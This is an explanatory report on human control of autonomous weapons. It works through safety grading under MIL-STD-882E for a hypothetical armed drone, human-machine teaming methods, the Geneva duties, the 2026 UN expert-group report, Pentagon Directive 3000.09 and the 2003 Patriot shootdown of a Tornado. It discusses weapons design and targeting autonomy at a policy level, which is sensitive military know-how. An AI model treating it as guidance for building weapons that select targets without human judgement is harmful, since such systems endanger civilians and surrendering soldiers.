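The index sets the "level of rigour", meaning how much analysis and testing engineers must do. At index 1, they must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

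A project can skip this work, but it must then record the function's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 or Low for index 4. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The grade therefore determines how much evidence a project is expected to produce, but does not forbid any design. Carmakers grade risk under a different standard, ISO 26262. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using it to support the military standard.

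Revision E dates from 2012, and the Pentagon amended it with Change 1 on 27 September 2023. A standards catalogue lists the amended text, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as active and most current. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1 and lists no alteration to the software tables. A year later, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but revision F was still only a plan that needed approval. An Air Force safety supplement of 1 May 2026 still relies on revision E with Change 1.

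### The drone's grades

A crash of the search drone could blind someone in one eye, so navigation, obstacle avoidance and the lost-link routine are Critical. A separate monitor opens the parachute if the drone leaves the search area, which puts navigation and the lost-link routine in category 2. Obstacle avoidance is in category 1 because it happens in a fraction of a second, too fast for anything to intervene. If the recogniser misses a walker, that person might die, but volunteers search the same ground and watch all the footage, so the software only informs them. The proposed drop point is also only advice. The kit then drops automatically and could injure someone badly enough to keep them off work.

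On the armed drone every function becomes Catastrophic, because a charge that goes off in the wrong place can kill.

| Function | Search drone | Armed, no approval | Armed, with approval and independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Critical, category 2: index 2 | Category 2: index 1 | Category 2: index 1 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Critical, category 1: index 1 | Category 1: index 1 | Category 1: index 1 |
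| Recognising people | Catastrophic, category 4: index 3 | Category 1: index 1 | Category 3: index 2 |
| Proposing a target | Marginal, category 4: index 4 | Category 1: index 1 | Category 3: index 2 |
| Releasing the payload | Marginal, category 1: index 3 | Category 1: index 1 | Category 3: index 2 |
| Acting when the link is lost | Critical, category 2: index 2 | Category 2: index 1 | Category 2: index 1 |

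Without human approval, all six functions of the armed drone get the same grade, so the index no longer helps a designer with limited money decide which function to work on first.

Approval improves the grade of only three functions, those whose output reaches the operator before anything happens, and only by one step. To gain that step, the project must meet Category 3, which requires independent backups for each hazard as well as someone to complete the command. An operator who looks at the same camera image as the software, with the software's box already drawn around a person, is hardly an independent backup, because a bad image misleads both. The project would also need something like a second type of sensor and a separate circuit that blocks release outside a set area. Without them, the functions stay at index 1. A ten-second veto before release would not improve the grade either, since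 categories 1 and 2 have the same index for Catastrophic hazards. On the search drone, approval with independent checks would move release from index 3 to index 4.

A mechanical fuze can reduce the danger of a navigation failure more than any operator could. If the fuze keeps the charge from exploding until the drone has received a valid release command, a crash of the armed drone is about as dangerous as a crash of the unarmed one. Navigation and the lost-link routine then return to their grades of Critical and index 2.

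This matches the standard's order of preference for safeguards. Engineers should first try to remove a hazard, then reduce it by redesign, then add safety devices, and then add warnings. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and engineers should avoid relying on these alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards.

The Department of the Air Force (2026), in its supplement for the Arnold engineering test complex, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. Analysts at Arnold who count human action as a major safeguard therefore must not rate the mishap as less likely than level C, which MIL-STD-882E defines as "occasional". Under that standard, an occasional Catastrophic mishap is a High risk.

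If the armed drone proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong, an operator with an error rate of 0.1 would approve two of the wrong ones. An operator with an error rate of 0.001 would approve one wrong target in every 50,000 proposals. Both figures assume that wrong proposals are no harder to judge than others, which is optimistic because of automation bias.

### Dangerous functions and unlawful ones

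Obstacle avoidance is the only function left at index 1 once both the fuze and the approval step are in place. That grade is reasonable as a measure of accidents, though few people would call obstacle avoidance the most troubling thing about an armed drone. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) gives the example of a weapon that navigates by recognising landmarks. If someone has labelled a turning point as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 metres, the weapon may well fly into the ground.

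The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* harm, such as the drone killing a bystander by mistake, which would be graded Catastrophic. Operators could therefore use the drone to commit a series of war crimes while its safety record stayed perfect. For example, if an operator deliberately approves an attack on a soldier who has surrendered, and the charge kills him, the drone has worked as designed and no mishap has occurred.

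Change 1 partly closes this gap. Hales reports that it added a definition of civilian harm, and it lists requirements for reducing that harm among those a project should identify. The Pentagon's action plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as a planned way to abort after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. None of this protects the surrendering soldier, who is not a civilian. US policy has a separate design rule for judging whether an attack is lawful. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a January 2023 directive that requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise judgement.

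The severity classes are also crude for this purpose, because one death, a hundred deaths and the loss of a $10 million aircraft all count as Catastrophic. A project that used only the index to decide where a person should take part would rank obstacle avoidance first, although that is where a person can help least. Designers need the grade to plan testing. To decide where human judgement belongs, they also need to know each function's purpose, which Conn and colleagues would have them record.

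### Functions that engineers cannot inspect

Index 1 requires an analysis of code, which works well for conventional software because inspectors can read the instructions and run tests showing that each condition affects the outcome as intended. A trained recogniser contains little conventional code. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of values learned from examples, few of which an inspector can interpret.

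Testing every possible input is not feasible, because a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 forms. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), Nagy, Sivapragasam and Loren Edwards studied this problem for the US Navy office that certifies weapons as safe. They conclude that a project probably cannot complete the full work for a trained function whose failure could be Catastrophic. If such a function controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information, the least demanding grade it can receive is category 3 with index 2.

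Human approval is attractive because it moves the recogniser from index 1 to index 2 and removes the task the recogniser is least able to pass. But index 2 still requires an analysis of architecture and design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such an analysis could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how a neural network works.

Their own method starts by scoring each function. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated images, and another if they built it from only a sample of the cases it could encounter. Any function that scores above zero needs special treatment. The drone's recogniser, trained on simulated hillsides and a few thousand photographs, would score two, while a navigation program that follows satellite waypoints by fixed rules would score zero.

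Designers must then document why conventional code could not do the job and whether a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check the function. If neither could, they must also describe the function's weaknesses, the source of its training data, and whether outsiders will review those data. The team developed these steps on a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and handing one to the wrong person counts as Catastrophic. The team had finished the design analysis but not the software, so the method is a reasoned but untested proposal.

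For the drone, the written explanation may be the most useful part. A rescue team could replace the recogniser with a simple rule that marks every warm object. Volunteers would waste time checking sheep, but engineers could inspect the rule. An army could not use such a rule to choose whom to attack, so it would have to admit in its written explanation that the function it can inspect least is also the most important one.

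### What the operator must observe, predict and direct

To work out how to involve a person, Nagy and Miller use interdependence analysis, a method from Matthew Johnson's group, which also criticised the substitution myth. Analysts break a job into tasks and list the capacities each task needs. For each capacity, they name who or what performs it and who could support the performer, then colour each party by its ability: green for fully capable, yellow for less than perfectly reliable, orange for some capacity but not enough, and red for none. If only one party has any ability in a given capacity, the job has a single point of failure.

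The analysts then work out what the supporting person must be able to observe, predict and direct. Applied to the armed drone, the result might look like this:

| Function | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Position, height and battery | The route for the next five minutes | Redraw the route or take manual control |
| Obstacle avoidance | Which sensors are working | Where the drone will slow down or climb | Set speed and distance limits before take-off |
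| Recognising people | The raw image beside the software's label | When labels become unreliable, as in fog | Correct a label or switch the recogniser off |
| Proposing a target | The evidence for the proposal | How the proposal would change with new evidence | Reject it or choose another |
| Releasing the payload | Whether the charge is armed | Where it will land and who is nearby | Approve or cancel |
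| Acting when the link is lost | The last known position | The path home | Nothing, except by limits set before take-off |

The columns overlap with three of NATO's six dimensions, but the analysis links them to particular functions and therefore to particular items on the screen. It also shows, in the last row, that the operator's colour for directing the drone is red.

Nagy and Miller apply the method to the same fictional delivery robots, whose interface has seven controls. Users can take over manually, change who receives a package, cancel a delivery, check the recipient by eye, abort the operation, change the required likelihood of success, and switch from a trained function to a conventional one. In the row for recognising the recipient, a person checks the identity as the robot sees it. They note that other systems may not allow this check, in which case the project may have to accept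 the risk.

Nagy and Miller are open about the purpose of the exercise. If a human role makes a function less autonomous, its criticality falls and it no longer needs a code check. A project under pressure could add an approval button just to claim the lower grade. Nagy and Miller see this danger, and write that final approval authority is "meaningless" unless the user knows enough to judge how well the algorithm is performing. Yet in their table, one person checking the robot's image is enough to reduce autonomy, which is a looser reading than category 3's requirement for independent backups.

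The colours are subjective too, and the amount of work grows quickly. Nagy and Miller count 31 possible root causes of failure, such as mislabelled data or an overloaded operator, and at least 15 weapon functions, which makes 465 combinations. The drone's six functions would make 186. Nagy and Miller conclude that the method does not completely solve the problem of evaluating trained functions, but they recommend that the Navy consider requiring it for projects that seek certification.

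In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) use a newer method to examine more closely how each exchange between person and machine can fail. They draw the steps each party takes, mark every point where information passes between them, and list what could go wrong there. They check whether the machine's output is accurate, biased, variable or unstable, whether its uncertainty is reported accurately, and whether it is robust in unusual conditions. They also consider whether people will use it as the designer intended.

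Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time may start to ignore the assistant, or may accept its advice without understanding it. One possible cause, they find, is that the sequence changes too often in response to small changes in the data. The armed drone could have the same fault. If its recogniser switches between "rifle" and "walking pole" several times a second, the operator has no stable identification to approve, even if the recogniser is right most of the time. An analyst can find this fault on paper, before anyone has designed the screen. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance once the system is in use.

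### Limits of authority

The operator cannot observe and direct everything at once, so the drone has to do some things alone and refer others to the operator. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) proposes an architecture for separating the two. It builds on an existing reference design for uncrewed vehicles, modelled on military command structures. The system's nodes are arranged in levels, and each node reports to only one node above it. A node may be a person, a machine or a mix of both, and a human team leader is at the top.

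Each node has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may carry out without referring to the node above. It may do nothing outside that range. For the armed drone, a designer might set these limits:

| Function | May do alone | Must refer to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follow any route inside the mission area | Any route outside it |
| Obstacle avoidance | Brake, climb or swerve | Nothing during the manoeuvre |
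| Recognising people | Label people in the image | Labels that conflict between sensors |
| Proposing a target | Rank and display candidates | Every proposal |
| Releasing the payload | Nothing | Every release |
| Acting when the link is lost | Make the charge safe, fly home and land | Nothing, since no link exists |

Suppose the drone meets a cloud bank near the edge of its area. The navigation node predicts the results of several plans, such as going round the cloud, climbing above it or waiting, and ranks them. Before acting, it checks whether the best plan is within its authority. If going round would take the drone outside the area, the node rejects that plan and checks the next. If no plan is within its authority, it carries out a fail-safe plan, such as hovering, and informs the node above, which may have the authority to solve the problem.

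This gives designers another way to deal with trained software. A learning algorithm may generate a plan, but that plan is weighed against others and has to pass the same check on authority. Engineers may be unable to explain why the algorithm selects one route, but they can define the boundary of the mission area in conventional code and inspect that code fully. Gillespie also wants certain critical actions to trigger an enquiry by the team leader before the system carries them out, because no leader could question every decision.

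Authority limits protect best where the drone can measure the relevant quantity directly, such as position, height, time or the state of the fuze. The drone can obey "Do not propose a target with civilians within 50 metres" only if its recogniser detects the civilians. If the recogniser misses them, the node treats the proposal as within its authority and does not refer it. The limit cannot correct this error, because it restricts only how the drone acts on the information it has. Gillespie names reliable identification of targets, non-targets and civilian objects as a principal issue for weapons, along with the integrity of the link.

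Referral also takes time. Gillespie requires that people have enough time and information for considered decisions, but says that measuring how long they need in a changing situation is an unsolved problem. A cautious designer who has the drone refer every doubtful label could overwhelm the operator with requests. The architecture partly addresses this by monitoring the leader's workload and suggesting ways to reduce it. Gillespie works through the design on paper, using examples such as a pilot about to release a weapon and a robot that cares for an elderly person at home, and does not report trials with operators.

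A drone that loses its link cannot refer decisions to its operator. The search drone can fly home, and at worst a walker waits longer for help. The armed drone may lose contact seconds before an attack that its operator has already approved. If it turns back whenever this happens, an enemy who knows that has a good reason to jam the signal. Some armies appear to have accepted letting the weapon release force on its own at this point. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that release force without human approval in the final stage of flight.

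In Gillespie's architecture, a drone could do this only if someone had included it in the drone's authorised power before take-off. An enquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether an earlier approval still counts once nobody can see what has changed on the ground, and who is recorded as responsible for the rule.

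## Rules for weapons: who selects and engages the target

The law partly determines whether an operator's approval still counts after the drone loses its link. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but lawyers generally treat its three basic duties in attack (distinction, proportionality and precaution) as customary law that binds every state. These duties fall on people and states, not machines, so a designer has to know which judgements the law requires a person to make, and at what point in an attack.

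### What the three duties ask of a person

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Software can make some of these distinctions well, since a tank has a recognisable shape. Others depend on what people are doing and why. A bridge or a bus becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must assume that the person is.

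Under the rule of proportionality, attacking a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are within 30 metres of an explosion. It cannot measure the military advantage in the same way, because the value of destroying a radar, for example, depends on the commander's plan. The law also gives no formula for weighing that value against civilian lives. Someone who knows the plan therefore has to make the comparison and be able to defend it later.

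The principle of precaution governs how people prepare and carry out an attack. Those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapon and method that harm civilians least, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The relevant duty for the drone with a broken link is the duty to cancel. The operator's approval may have been lawful on the facts known at the time, but it did not end the duty to keep checking. Nobody can expect the operator to react to something no one could see. But the designer had decided long before whether the drone would carry on or turn back without a link, and so helped to determine what would be feasible.

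These duties concern attacks, so they apply most to two of the drone's functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Selection determines what the drone will strike, and most questions of distinction arise there. Engagement commits the drone to using force, so it is the last moment when anyone can weigh civilian harm or call off the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has long called these the "critical functions". The discussion largely excludes obstacle avoidance, which had the most demanding grade on the Pentagon's accident scale, and software that only recommends targets, such as the supply ship's labelling tool. Such software can still influence which target a person selects.

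### The Red Cross position

In an advocacy paper, ICRC (2026), the Red Cross supports a "two-tier" approach to weapons that perform the critical functions alone. It would prohibit some of these autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A longer legal paper, ICRC (2026), identifies two kinds to prohibit: weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly. The rest would face limits on their target types and on the duration, area and scale of their operation. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would also have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

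The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compared this position with a draft that a UN expert group was about to finish. The ICRC endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty but found two serious gaps.

One gap was the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross proposed to outlaw those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any whose target profile (the description a weapon compares with what its sensors detect) represents a person. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to criminals and armed groups.

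The other gap concerned which objects autonomous weapons may target. Earlier drafts had limited them to objects that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships, and the Red Cross wanted this limit restored. A warship rarely changes status, but in the Red Cross's example, a civilian bus carries troops in the morning and returns to its ordinary route before the strike.

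The restriction would determine which target types engineers may load into the weapon. An autonomous anti-vehicle drone could have tanks in its target library but not lorries. This would reduce mistakes about the target but would not show who is standing next to it, so the Red Cross also wants to keep these weapons away from civilians.

### What the UN group adopted

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Its expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains "elements of an instrument", meaning agreed building blocks for a possible future agreement, and is not itself a treaty.

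The group's working definition covers any combination of weapons and technical components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target and cause loss of life without intervention by a person operating it. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair said for the record that a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on them. If the armed drone has a mode in which it can attack without approval, it stays within the definition unless the designer removes that capability, even if an army promises never to use that mode.

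The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. If an officer tells the drone to destroy any tank in a valley, the drone selects which tanks to attack, and the definition applies. If the officer has identified one particular formation of tanks, a person has determined the group, and the chair's explanation implies that the definition does not apply, even if the hardware and the tanks destroyed are the same.

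Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the definition leaves important matters open. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded, for example, a weather station that only sends useful data to a missile battery. The new wording, "operating together", is looser, although the chair said it had the same meaning. In a network, different sensors may find the target on different days, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination forms the weapon. Read literally, the definition could require states to review a sensor as part of a weapon just because it might supply data for an attack.

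A draft from nine months earlier, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), details what the group expected of designers. Its prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of these weapons. The right-hand column below applies the main measures to the armed drone, as if it could attack without approval.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What the drone's designers would have to provide |
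|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Settings that the commander fills in before take-off and the drone cannot exceed |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person, including through learning during the mission | A recogniser and target list that stay fixed in flight |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | A stop command, and a fuze that makes the charge safe when the link or battery fails |
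| Understandable controls, and measures against automation bias | The raw image beside the label, and trials that include wrong proposals |
| Realistic testing, and a new legal review after significant changes to targeting | Trials among simulated civilians, and a fresh review when engineers retrain the recogniser |

Two of these rows require prior control, and the row on deactivation allows a built-in mechanism in place of a live command. The draft did not require anyone to watch the drone throughout its flight.

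Most of this remained until the final week. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty said states should keep these parts of the human-control paragraph: a responsible chain of command, operational restrictions, a guarantee that only a person can change the targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Docherty also asked the group to use the word "human" with both "judgment" and "control". Turkey's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment", which does not require the control to be human.

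Two days after Docherty spoke, the chair circulated a revised text and explained the changes, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. The chair had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful systems because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. A change that matters more to engineers concerns the requirement that states ensure people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Since nobody can guarantee what a person understands, the revised text required that these *can* be understood. A manufacturer could meet the new requirement with a clear manual and a good display, even if crews never learned to use them.

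The chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the final report still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

### What states still dispute

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, while other states see gaps in accountability. Russia accepts the need for human control but told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also reads the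 rule on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand.

A design team could satisfy Turkey's reading by setting suitable limits before launch. Under the Red Cross proposals, the team would also have to exclude people from the target library and provide for effective supervision. Delegations accepted the adopted report's wording with different designs in mind, so the wording does not settle the choice between them.

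The convention's members met again in November and agreed on the 21st to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed to start negotiating rules at once, but any of the 128 parties could block that. The agreement leaves open whether the eventual rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the American delegation had proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. A manufacturer who starts work now may therefore finish a weapon before any new international rule exists.

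### The American directive

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, already applies to American projects. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It has also had influence well beyond the United States. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of lethal autonomous weapons to the 2012 text.

The directive separates weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon system selects and engages targets by itself once activated. An *operator-supervised* autonomous system does the same, but is designed so that an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

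Under these definitions, a drone that loses its link just after the operator has approved an attack on a particular lorry remains semi-autonomous while it flies on towards that lorry. If it loses sight of the lorry and picks another, it has become autonomous. The 2012 edition prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. This rule covers who selects the target, but not what the drone should do if a school bus stops beside the lorry after the link fails.

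The directive's central design rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the UN group, the US government explained that no fixed level suits every context, and that people can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. An operator need not see each target if a commander has made those decisions well.

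Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must include realistic conditions and adversaries who adapt. If the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the project must test it again.

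Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review matters most for design because the project must show how people will exercise judgement while engineers can still easily change the design. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

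Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects as targets;
- similar weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jammers, against objects.

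An exempt weapon must still meet the design and testing rules. Mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons are outside the directive altogether.

The supply ship's gun would be exempt if its operator approved each shot. It would probably remain exempt in an automatic mode if an operator could stop it and it fired only at uncrewed boats. The exemption for local defence would not cover a weapon that selected people as targets on its own. The senior officials could still approve such a weapon, since the directive prohibits no class of autonomous weapon, and this is where American policy differs most from the Red Cross position.

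The definitions were debated again in 2026 as the Pentagon pushed to put AI into more weapons. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. As of July, the update had evidently not been made, so a project that begins later has to confirm which edition is in force before it relies on an exemption.

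### Checking definitions function by function

The engineers Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga (2016) examined whether definitions like these could guide a designer. They treated this as a function allocation problem, listing whether a person or a machine performs each function in the Pentagon's three classes of weapon. They then checked the lists against published definitions of meaningful human control. They found the definitions inconsistent about which human and machine responsibilities to regulate, and not specific enough to build into a design.

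A similar exercise with the 2023 classes gives the following allocation.

| Function | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mission's target types, area and duration | Person | Person | Person |
| Find and track candidates | Person, machine or both | Machine | Machine |
| Select the individual target or specific group | Person | Machine | Machine |
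| Time and carry out the attack | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Stop an attack under way | Depends on the weapon | Person | No one, unless by chance of design |

If meaningful human control is defined as requiring a person to select every target, only the semi-autonomous weapon qualifies. If the definition instead requires that a person can always stop the attack, the operator-supervised weapon qualifies, but a semi-autonomous missile that nobody can recall after launch does not. If it requires only that a person set suitable limits beforehand, all three types of weapon can qualify.

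Canellas and Haga's lists are most useful at the start of a project, when they reveal a function that everyone assumed someone else would perform. They do not show whether the people named on them can do their jobs. Patriot air-defence crews were on such a list in 2003 and still shot down friendly aircraft. Tests of timing and comprehension, like those based on NATO's dimensions, are still needed afterwards.

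### Whether limits set beforehand are enough

The disputes over wording stem from a disagreement about whether a person must judge each target shortly before the strike or whether earlier control is enough.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021) reject a single level of human control for all weapons, because a close-in gun defending a ship presents different risks from a drone searching for targets over a town. But they hold that people must fill three roles whatever the level. A "fail-safe actor" helps prevent the weapon from making an indiscriminate attack. An "accountability attractor" can be held responsible under criminal law. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that only moral agents make decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

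Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the stricter levels of control by default, because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave. States could agree internationally on a list of exceptions where less control still preserves all three roles. For a designer, this reverses the burden of proof in the American directive, which lets Pentagon officials approve an autonomous weapon if the Pentagon's own evidence satisfies them. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, other states would have to accept that kind of weapon first. This protects better against wishful testing but is much slower. The list of exceptions could stay empty for years, even for defences that navies already use, given how little the consensus process produced in November.

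Wood (2025) argues that limits set beforehand can be enough without live supervision. The legal duties give this argument some support, since they fall on the people who plan and decide on an attack, and every attack is planned. Goalkeeper's crew, for example, judges the surroundings before switching on the weapon's automatic mode.

The argument's scope depends on how quickly the facts behind the plan go out of date. Suppose an operator checks the area around a parked radar, sees no civilians, and lets the drone attack later without checking again. If civilians arrive at random, on average once every two hours, the probability that someone has arrived after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/120). The figures below are invented and include a second case at sea, where a civilian boat passes on average once every 200 hours.

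| Time since the last human check | Near a village | Open sea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 0.2% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 1% |

A two-hour limit provides most of the protection of a live supervisor at sea, but near the village it leaves the original check almost worthless, and only a short limit or a second look would help. The law sets no acceptable percentage, and a commander rarely knows the true rate of arrivals. That uncertainty supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default. The difference between the columns supports Wood's view that live supervision is not always necessary, and it gives designers a reason to let commanders tighten the duration and area settings for each mission.

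People are the hardest targets to cover with limits set in advance. A radar stays a radar for the whole flight, but a soldier can surrender in a second, and no time limit set at headquarters can allow for that. An artillery shell cannot detect a surrender either, but it usually lands within a minute or two of someone's decision to fire at a particular place. A drone that waits for hours and strikes whoever matches a profile leaves far more time for its target to become protected from attack.

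Better recognition software might one day detect a surrender reliably and weaken this practical objection, but the Red Cross also has a moral one. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that having an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line and is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm in war, though it offered no figures. If that proved true, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to defend the moral line despite those deaths.

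The Red Cross has continued its advocacy since the conference. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, calls for revisiting a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. Such a ban would be hard to build into a machine. An anti-tank drone needs to recognise people to hold its fire near them, and after a change of settings it could use the same recogniser to target them. Its designers would have to make that change impossible in the field, or at least ensure that the system records who made it.

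## The Patriot missile system in 2003: a human check that failed

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. The soldiers at its controls could stop it from firing, as many proposed rules for autonomous weapons would require. Patriot batteries still shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

### How software and crew shared the work

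A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the system's two operating modes divide the work.

| Function | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
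| Detect, track and classify an object | Software | Software |
| Compare the classification with outside information | Crew | Crew, if time allows |
| Decide to fire | Crew; without approval, nothing launches | Software, unless the crew halts it |
| Guide the missile | Software | Software |
| Abort the missile in flight | Crew | Crew |

Switching to automatic mode moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop for the decision to fire. In both modes, the crew starts from the software's classification.

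Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the radar picture is more ambiguous. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army left the war confident in the automatic mode, and then cut its crews' training and experience level.

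Hawley's main criticism of the design is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence an engagement.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picked it up on radar. The battery's software compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The descending Tornado met these criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

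The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so the crew launched a Patriot missile. It hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, early in the aircraft's descent. It killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

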